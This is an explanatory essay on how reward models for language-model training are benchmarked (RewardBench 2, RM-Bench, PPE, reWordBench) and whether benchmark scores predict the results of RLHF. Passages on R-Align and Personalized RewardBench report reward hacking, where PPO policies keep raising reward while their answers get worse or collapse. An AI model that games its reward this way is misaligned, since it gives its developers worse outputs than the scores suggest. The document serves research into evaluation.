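The first widely used response set was *RewardBench* (2024). It contains prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and a model is right if it scores the preferred one higher. The set soon became too easy. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions accuracies of 95% or more, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now marks the benchmark as saturated.

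RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | The answer is incorrect | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check of every item |
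| Safety | 450 | It wrongly complies or wrongly refuses | A language model applied written criteria, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | They checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of the many correct answers | Manual check |

About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which the researchers obtained with the users' consent. They started with around 3,000 prompts, removed unsuitable ones, and confirmed that the rest didn't overlap with twenty common tests of language models. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts themselves.

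The responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. A varied pool matters because reward models favour responses from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues tested this using responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. They converted each reward model's scores to ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks. Reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did. If most of the correct responses in a benchmark came from Llama models, Llama-based reward models would have an unfair advantage.

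The kind of error also affects how difficult a response set is for reward models. For the factuality items, the researchers sampled ordinary responses and also told models to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong responses were sampled the ordinary way. A set made entirely of planted errors would therefore overstate how well reward models detect the mistakes language models make on their own.

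For prompts that test precise instruction following, all four responses come from the same language model, so their general quality is roughly equal and the right choice depends on which response obeys the constraint. With responses from different models, a good answer that breaks the constraint could be paired with a poor answer that obeys it, and it isn't obvious which one a reward model should prefer.

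### Scoring and top results

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

Ties works differently because a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers. One part of the score requires every correct answer to beat every incorrect one. The other requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to exceed the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores red, green and blue at 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, and brown at 1.0, meets both conditions. One that scores them at 9, 5 and 4, and brown at 3.5, meets only the first. Training with the second model would push a language model much more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering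 "brown".

A language model can also act as the reward model. Malik and colleagues asked it either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10. Ratings often tie, so a two-way tie for first place earns half a point, a three-way tie a third and a four-way tie a quarter. They report whichever method gave the higher score. This gives language-model judges a small advantage, because an ordinary reward model is scored only once.

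These are some of the leading scores in their ranking, in which the latest model with a date in its name is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
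| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) reported the same 84.1 for the Skywork model, though other systems may have scored higher by then. Stanford AIMS Lab's undated *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not saturated.

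Small differences in the average mean little. If the prompts are treated as independent, the score of 84.1 has a 95% margin of error of about two points, as large as the Skywork model's lead over second place. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would estimate their difference more precisely. The score for precise instructions has a larger margin, about seven points, because it is based on only 160 prompts.

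The order also depends on how the domains are weighted. Gemini 2.5 Pro is three points ahead of INF-ORM in the table, but if every prompt counted equally, INF-ORM would lead by 81.3 to 80.4 because the large Safety and Focus domains would count for more. A developer training a model to solve maths problems should probably pay more attention to the maths scores than to either average.

### Style, human votes and rewritten inputs

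RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell good content from impressive presentation. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each of about 1,330 prompts has three correct and three incorrect responses. Each group has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine pairs:

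- In the three hard pairs, the correct response has the plainer style.
- In the three normal pairs, the styles match.
- In the three easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style.

A model that always preferred the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy pairs, 0% on the hard ones and about 50% on the normal ones. Its average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing, but the three separate scores would show its bias toward elaborate responses.

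*RM-Bench* (2024) found that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the worse response. Newer models do much better. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 2024 Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on easy pairs and 42.1% on hard ones, while a newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 97.6% and 93.5%. The older model scored 75.3 on RewardBench 2, so a good overall score there doesn't rule out a strong bias towards style.

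Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has two parts. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the first has 16,038 pairs of responses with human preferences. The second has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts, which come from tests of knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following whose answers a program can check. Together they contain 113,836 responses. The human preferences cover qualities such as tone that no program can check, while the second part tests whether a reward model recognises correct answers.

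These two references can favour different models. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. But three of the models were deliberately poor, and without them the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.46. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and the first RewardBench falls much less, from 0.97 to about 0.90. Benchmarks based on correctness therefore rank these models fairly similarly, while human votes rank them noticeably differently.

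Wu and colleagues tested the robustness of ten leading reward models by rewriting the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then measuring how far accuracy fell. Some rewrites are artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate typing errors, paraphrase the text, or shorten the variable names in a program.

Accuracy fell substantially on many of the rewrites, sometimes below random guessing. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original text was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

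In the same paper, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat items, this model was less accurate than a standard one on the original text (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the rewritten text (82.6% against 78.3%). An evaluator with only the original items would have picked the standard model, even though its accuracy fell more when the text was rewritten.

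On such a test, failures on typing errors and paraphrases matter more than failures on prompts encoded by shifting each letter 13 places through the alphabet. Real users produce typing errors and paraphrases, while a reward model may fail on an encoded prompt because it can't decode the question.

### Why scores from different formats can't be compared

One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how much the format matters:

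| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Random guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RewardBench | Prefer the better of two responses | 50% | 88.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the right response out of four | 25%, except for Ties | 72.6 |
| RM-Bench | Prefer the correct response in nine pairs | 50% | 70.1 |
| PPE, human votes | Prefer the response that people chose | 50% | 63.2 |

The model scores similarly on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, but its scores are 48 and 20 points above random guessing, respectively. Rescaling every score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1 would turn these two into about 0.63 and 0.40. That would remove the difference in chance levels, but not the differences in how hard the prompts are or how subtle the errors are.

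Pairwise accuracy can't be converted into best-of-four accuracy either. Suppose each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and a model prefers the right response to a wrong one 80% of the time. If it gets all three comparisons wrong on 20% of prompts and none wrong on the rest, it picks the right response out of four 80% of the time. If it never gets more than one comparison wrong per prompt, its mistakes affect 60% of prompts, and it picks the right response only 40% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 0.8³, or about 51%.

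*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge long research reports, using several formats. One reward model preferred the better of two reports 60.5% of the time, picked the best of four 51.5% of the time, and put all four in the right order 24.2% of the time. The last figure is far above chance, because a random order of four reports is right only 4.2% of the time (1 in 24).

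Scores with the same benchmark name may come from different tests. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the maths and safety prompts from RewardBench 2. On those two domains, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 89.0, higher than the 87.2 of the Skywork model that leads the full ranking. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others to develop its method. It tests on the remaining 1,263 prompts, only 60 of which are for precise instructions.

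The treatment of equal scores can matter just as much. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge videos, reports results under two rules for ties. VisionReward, which expressed no preference on 21% of pairs, ranks seventh if those pairs count as wrong and second if they are left out. Leaving them out lets a model avoid being scored on pairs that are difficult for it.

### Faults in the data

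In the easiest chat items of the first RewardBench, preferred responses average 2,283 characters and rejected ones 646. For dangerous requests, where the right response is a refusal, preferred responses average 597 characters and rejected ones 1,828. A reward model that only measured length could therefore do very well on one group and very badly on the other. A simple check is to score the dataset with a rule such as "the longest response wins" and see whether it beats random guessing in any domain.

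Formatting can also reveal which response is correct. Wu and colleagues found that in every maths item of the first RewardBench, the final answer appeared in a box in the correct response and under a heading in the incorrect one. When they swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy depended on the formatting.

*Label noise.* If a share e of the labels in a pairwise test are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

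a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 30% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 80% will score 68% and 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 6. Such noise may partly explain why the 14 better models that Malik and colleagues trained all scored between 59.5 and 63.5 on PPE's human votes. People also disagree because they want different things, in which case neither label is wrong.

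Labels from language models have a different weakness, which is that models can share the same errors. RewardBench 2 checked its factuality items by having GPT-4o judge each response and then having Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each set of four. It discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This surely removed many wrong labels, but probably also many of the hardest questions. Errors that both models make remain, and a reward model that makes the same errors is scored as correct.

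A reward model may have trained on the test prompts or near-copies of them, a problem called prompt contamination. Developers of many of the top models on the first RewardBench had unintentionally trained them on contaminated, AI-generated data. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

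Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, but that drop alone is not evidence of contamination, because picking one response out of four is harder than picking one out of two. The new prompts were unseen when the researchers collected them, but now that the benchmark is public, they can leak into training data too.

*Outdated responses.* The responses in RewardBench 2 come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The safety items also include responses from Llama 2, because most newer models refused correctly and the researchers needed examples of bad behaviour. Reward models now have to judge responses from much stronger language models, whose mistakes are likely to be rarer and harder to spot. High accuracy on the older responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will catch these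 mistakes.

An evaluator can keep the prompts and sample new responses from the language model that the reward model will help train. Someone then has to label these responses and score every reward model on them, because results on the old responses no longer apply.

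## Whether fixed-set scores predict the trained language model

A developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score assumes that a higher score will lead to a better language model. Researchers have questioned this assumption since at least 2024, when Wen, Lou and colleagues asked in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* whether accuracy on such benchmarks is related to the language model's later performance at all. Experiments since then suggest that the answer depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

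### Picking a response and training a policy

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

Best-of-N results should be easier to predict from a benchmark than reinforcement learning results. Picking the best of 16 responses is almost the same task as picking the best of four, and only the order of the scores matters in both. Best-of-N also limits how much the language model's behaviour can change. If a response makes up a share p of what the language model writes, the chance that it appears among 16 samples is at most 16p, so best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as common. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in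 limit and can turn a response that the language model almost never wrote into its usual one.

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and following instructions. For each reward model, the researchers graded only the responses it scored highest. The average grade had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Scores in the benchmark's maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well.

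They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. With three stronger ones, more of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to tasks that the language model gets right only some of the time. It also comes from reward models with a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### Seventeen policies trained with PPO

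Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They ran PPO separately with each of 17 of their own reward models, using a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and measured each resulting language model's average score on nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

Nine of the reward models were reasonably good and matched the policy, meaning that they started from a Tulu model and learned from preferences on the same kind of prompts that PPO used. Three more also matched the policy, but the researchers deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. Two started from a Tulu model but learned only from a different set of prompts. The last three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

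| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matching, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

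The best-of-16 and PPO columns average over different tests, so the numbers in one column aren't comparable with those in the other.

The nine good, matching models differ by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them with PPO differ by at most 1.2 points. The model that produced the best policy had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. This may be partly a ceiling effect. All nine policies scored close to the 60.3 of a language model trained directly on the same Tulu preference data, without a reward model, so there may have been little more to gain from those data.

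The three reward models that started from Llama have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them barely improved. For the one with a benchmark score of 72.6, which scored so differently under different test formats, the policy went from 54.1 to 54.5.

Some comparisons vary only the starting model. One Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones learned from the same preferences, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama-based model scored 69.5 on the benchmark and produced a policy that scored 56.4. The Tulu-based ones scored 60.0 and 58.9, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. The starting models are quite similar, since both are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers didn't try reward models that split text into tokens differently from the policy, because PPO is complicated to set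 up with them. The experiment therefore doesn't test pairing, for example, a Qwen reward model with a Llama policy.

The correlations calculated from the published scores depend heavily on which reward models they include:

| Reward models included | Correlation of RewardBench 2 with best-of-16 | Correlation of RewardBench 2 with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Without the three deliberately poor ones | 0.65 | −0.72 |
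| Only the nine good, matching ones | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Across all 17 models, the benchmark appears to predict the PPO result fairly well, but almost entirely because it identifies the three models that nobody would use. Without them, models with higher scores tend to produce worse policies. With nine models, a correlation of −0.26 is too close to zero to mean anything. The best-of-16 correlation is positive in every row, but it also depends on the range of models. It falls from 0.71 to 0.35 when the lowest-scoring of the nine is left out.

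Benchmarks other than RewardBench 2 have the same problem. On the first RewardBench, a Llama-based reward model scored 89.3 and the policy trained with it reached 56.4, while a Tulu-based reward model scored 76.2 and its policy reached 60.7. Scores on RM-Bench and PPE didn't predict which reward models were better for PPO either.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. This is fair to reward models that need different settings, but it hides any later decline. They repeated the runs for the high-scoring, mismatched models with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from their own language model, instead of downloading the high-scoring one.

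### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders responses, so it doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of these gaps matters for training.

Suppose a language model chooses from a fixed list of responses to a prompt. It has a number θᵢ for each response i, and raising this number makes the response more likely. Plain gradient training, without a KL penalty, changes each θᵢ in proportion to its effect on the expected reward J:

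∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

- pᵢ is the probability that the language model gives response i.
- rᵢ is the reward model's score for it.
- J is the average score of the responses that the language model currently gives.

If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, rᵢ − J is close to zero for each of them, and pᵢ is close to zero for all the others. Every change is then tiny, so the language model hardly learns. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that a particular language model gives to a prompt.

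For example, take a language model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time and makes a subtle mistake the other 90%. A benchmark has one response of each kind, plus two bad responses from older language models that this one would almost never write:

| Response | How often the language model writes it | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 10% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
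| B, subtle mistake | 90% | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| C, off-topic | Almost never | −0.90 | −1.0 |
| D, gibberish | Almost never | −1.00 | −0.5 |

The accurate reward model orders all six pairs correctly. The other ranks gibberish above an off-topic answer, so its accuracy is 83%. But the language model needs to learn to write A instead of B, and the gradient for A is 0.1 × 0.9 times the gap between their scores. That is 0.0018 with the accurate reward model and 0.09 with the other. If each training step adds 0.1 times the gradient, going from 10% correct answers to 90% takes about 6,600 steps with the accurate reward model and about 130 with the less accurate one.

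With a KL penalty, the difference remains however long training lasts. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.05, the accurate reward model multiplies them by about 1.5, so the share of correct answers rises from 10% to 14%. With the other reward model, the share rises to almost 100%.

Both reward models already use the range from −1 to 1, so they differ in more than overall scale. A developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by 50 to widen the gap between A and B, but this would also magnify any noise in the scores. Some algorithms rescale scores automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Without noise, the two reward models in the example would then train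 the language model equally well. Real scores are noisy, and Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held in experiments with GRPO.

They also prove that, in general, the time training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance for the initial policy over the training prompts. This bound applies to both the ground-truth reward and the reward model's own scores. The actual slowdown can be greater than the bound implies. In the example, the accurate model's variance is 2,500 times smaller, which raises the minimum time by a factor of about 14, but training takes 50 times as long.

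A second theorem shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast improvement. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another that orders at most 2/n of the pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible responses. With 100 responses, that is 2% of the pairs, or 99 of 4,950. A reward model could get this score by ranking the best response first and the others in reverse order. Its ranking would be nearly useless as a description of what people prefer, but it would still push the language model towards the best response.

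Which reward model works best also depends on the language model being trained. A weaker language model that writes B half the time and C the other half would learn quickly from the accurate reward model, which scores B and C 1.88 apart. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can work better for one initial policy and a different reward model for another, which would mean that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer.

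Variance affects how quickly a policy learns, but high variance isn't a goal in itself. The policy can learn the wrong thing if the reward model is inaccurate on the policy's own responses. For example, if the less accurate reward model swapped its scores for A and B, the gap would still be 1, but the language model would learn to make the mistake more often.

The second theorem and the result about different policies assume a separate adjustable number for every response, and all the proofs assume exact gradients. But real language models share parameters between responses and learn from samples. Razin and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, were consistent with the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the ground-truth reward, because the learned scores were further apart.

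Low variance might explain why the Tulu policy did poorly when trained with the Llama-based reward models. Malik and colleagues instead attribute the result to the mismatch between the reward models and the policy. The PPO scores alone aren't enough to tell whether those reward models failed to separate the policy's responses, ranked them wrongly, or rewarded something the nine tests didn't measure.

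### Do newer benchmarks predict better?

Several later studies claim to have found a fixed test that does predict the result of reinforcement learning. All of them tested their own benchmark or measure.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest numbers from a reasonably large set of reward models. Its benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering common knowledge, values, safety and language, and a reward model must pick the one appropriate response out of four. The researchers trained a Tulu policy with GRPO on each of 17 reward models, then tested the policies' cultural knowledge. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (r² above 0.6, p < 0.001). Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench into other languages, accounted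 for less than 10%.

CARB's correlation seems to contradict the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, who used the same initial policy and the same number of reward models, but the two results may be more similar than they look. Over all 17 of Malik and colleagues' models, r² is 0.51, even though their benchmark did not help to choose among the good ones. It would be useful to know whether CARB's correlation holds among its highest-scoring reward models alone. CARB's advantage over M-RewardBench is more convincing, because the two benchmarks were compared on the same reward models and policies. CARB probably has this advantage because it tests the same skill as the final evaluation.

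In the study, GPT-4o turned source material into questions, checked the finished benchmark and graded the policies' open-ended answers. If it favours a certain style, both the benchmark and the final grades could reflect that. However, one of the three final evaluations compares answers with a key, and the correlation was strong there too.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better of two responses. The researchers first compared two models with almost the same accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B picked the right response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, and the two were also within a point of each other on RewardBench 2 and PPE. The researchers then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B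 kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

This is a clear case of overoptimisation, in which a policy keeps earning more reward while its responses get worse. Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as a bulleted list, and that the policy learned to supply the wrong reason. They therefore proposed the F-Score, which is the share of items on which a reward model both picks the right response and gives a reason that matches a reference explanation:

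F-Score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with a mismatched reason)

For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, 59% of the correct choices had a mismatched reason, so its F-Score is 74.7 × 0.41 = 30.6. Qwen3-14B's F-Score is 74.1 × 0.60 = 44.5.

Across the reward models used for training, the F-Score on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.947 with the average score of the trained policies, while ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.366. The results on RewardBench 2 and PPE were similar. But the correlations appear to rest on seven reward models, and RRM-32B, the one that collapsed, has a large influence. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of 0.90 for the F-Score and 0.81 for accuracy, a small difference with six models. A higher F-Score also doesn't always mean a better policy. Extra training on preference labels lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's F-Score from 44.5 to 40.1, but the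 resulting policy scored slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

Two of the seven reward models came from the researchers' own method, which trains a model to give reasons that match reference explanations, so the F-Score partly measures how well that training worked. The language model Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Its judgments agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.90), though the check covered only 53 items. The F-Score may well be a useful warning sign, but it applies only to reward models that write down their reasons, and those reasons may not be the ones that determined the model's choice.

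Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) present the weakest evidence, in *Personalized RewardBench*. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of good responses, and only one response in each pair suits the particular user. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the performance of the policies each one produced. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89.

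The correlations are based on only six reward models. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs in each subject area, but this makes each accuracy more precise without adding to the number of models. With so few, a single model can change the correlations considerably. InternLM2 1.8B had by far the lowest accuracy, about 54% on average, yet it came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues also graded the policies on the benchmark's own questions and criteria, which should favour the benchmark.

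Its raw results are more informative than its correlations, because they show the same six reward models in both uses. The language model's average score was 0.136 before any selection or training:

| Reward model | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |
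| InternLM2 20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |

Best-of-16 sampling improved scores with every reward model. PPO improved them much more with two of the reward models but lowered them substantially with two others. With the 20-billion-parameter reward model, the score on questions about society and culture fell from 0.138 to 0.009. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective kept the policy close to where it started. The policy also had only half a billion parameters, and larger policies may behave differently. But the results illustrate why a test that works for choosing a best-of-N reward model may not be enough for choosing one for reinforcement learning.

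### Testing on the responses of one policy

These results are a good reason to use policy-relative evaluation, which tests reward models on the responses of the language model that the developer wants to train. Razin and colleagues point out that during training, a reward model only scores the current policy's responses to the training prompts. If these prompts and responses differ much from a benchmark's, accuracy on the benchmark may be misleading.

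Before training starts, there is only one policy, and none of the candidate reward models has influenced it. The developer can sample responses from this policy once and score them with every candidate. This avoids the unfairness of testing each reward model on data from its own trained policy. The dataset is still shared and fixed, but it covers the kinds of responses the policy will produce when training begins.

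The main objection to fixed-set scores is that they soon go out of date. In the earlier example, the less accurate reward model has a variance of 0.09 when the language model is right 10% of the time. Once the language model is right 99% of the time, the variance is about 0.01, although the reward model hasn't changed. The reward model's accuracy can change too, because the language model starts to write responses that weren't in the sample. A high score at the start is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model will perform later in training, when overoptimisation tends to appear.

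A developer with a different language model also can't use policy-relative scores to choose a reward model, and readers can't compare results from papers that test on different policies. A public benchmark gives everyone the same test and identifies very poor reward models. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the three matching models that scored below 45 all led to worse policies than the nine that scored higher.

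A more dangerous problem is that a sample of a policy's own responses may not reveal serious errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a rare response, training can make that response the usual one, as in the earlier example of the harmful action. But a sample from the untrained policy may not contain that response at all. A broad dataset that includes deliberately strange responses is more likely to expose the error.

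### Adding fresh responses to a shared set

The two kinds of test miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both. A developer could do this as follows:

1. Score all the candidates on a broad public set and drop the ones that do badly.
2. Sample perhaps 16 responses to each of several hundred training prompts from the language model before training.
3. Label pairs of these responses, and measure each remaining candidate's accuracy and reward variance on them.
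4. Find the responses that each candidate scores highest, put them all together, and have people check them for obvious faults.
5. Train briefly with the most promising candidate, sample from the new policy, and score all the candidates again on the enlarged set.

The developer needs to put reward variance on a common scale before comparing candidates. One option is to divide the standard deviation of a reward model's scores on the policy's responses by the standard deviation of its scores on the broad set, with both calculated within each prompt. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio. In the example with responses A to D, the ratio is 0.006 for the accurate reward model and 0.41 for the other.

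The fourth step looks for errors that favour bad responses, because training will exploit them. Checking only the top response from each candidate requires far fewer labels than checking everything. This check can still miss very rare responses, so the developer should also ask other language models to write responses with known faults, such as padding or false confidence, and add them to the set.

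The fifth step favors candidates that the developer hasn't trained on yet, because the new responses come from a policy trained with one particular reward model. If that model overrates something, its policy will produce plenty of examples, while the other candidates' errors stay hidden. Training briefly with two or three candidates and combining their responses reduces this bias but gives up some of the savings from not training policies.

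Accuracy on the broad set and accuracy on the fresh responses should stay separate, because the weight given to each can change which reward model ranks first. Suppose one reward model scores 85% on the broad set and 60% on the fresh responses, while another scores 78% and 72%. The second leads by 75% to 72.5% if the two parts count equally, but the first leads by 80% to 76.8% if the broad set counts for 80%. The first may be the better choice for best-of-N sampling with many different language models. The second looks more promising for training this particular language model, but a short training run is the only direct test.
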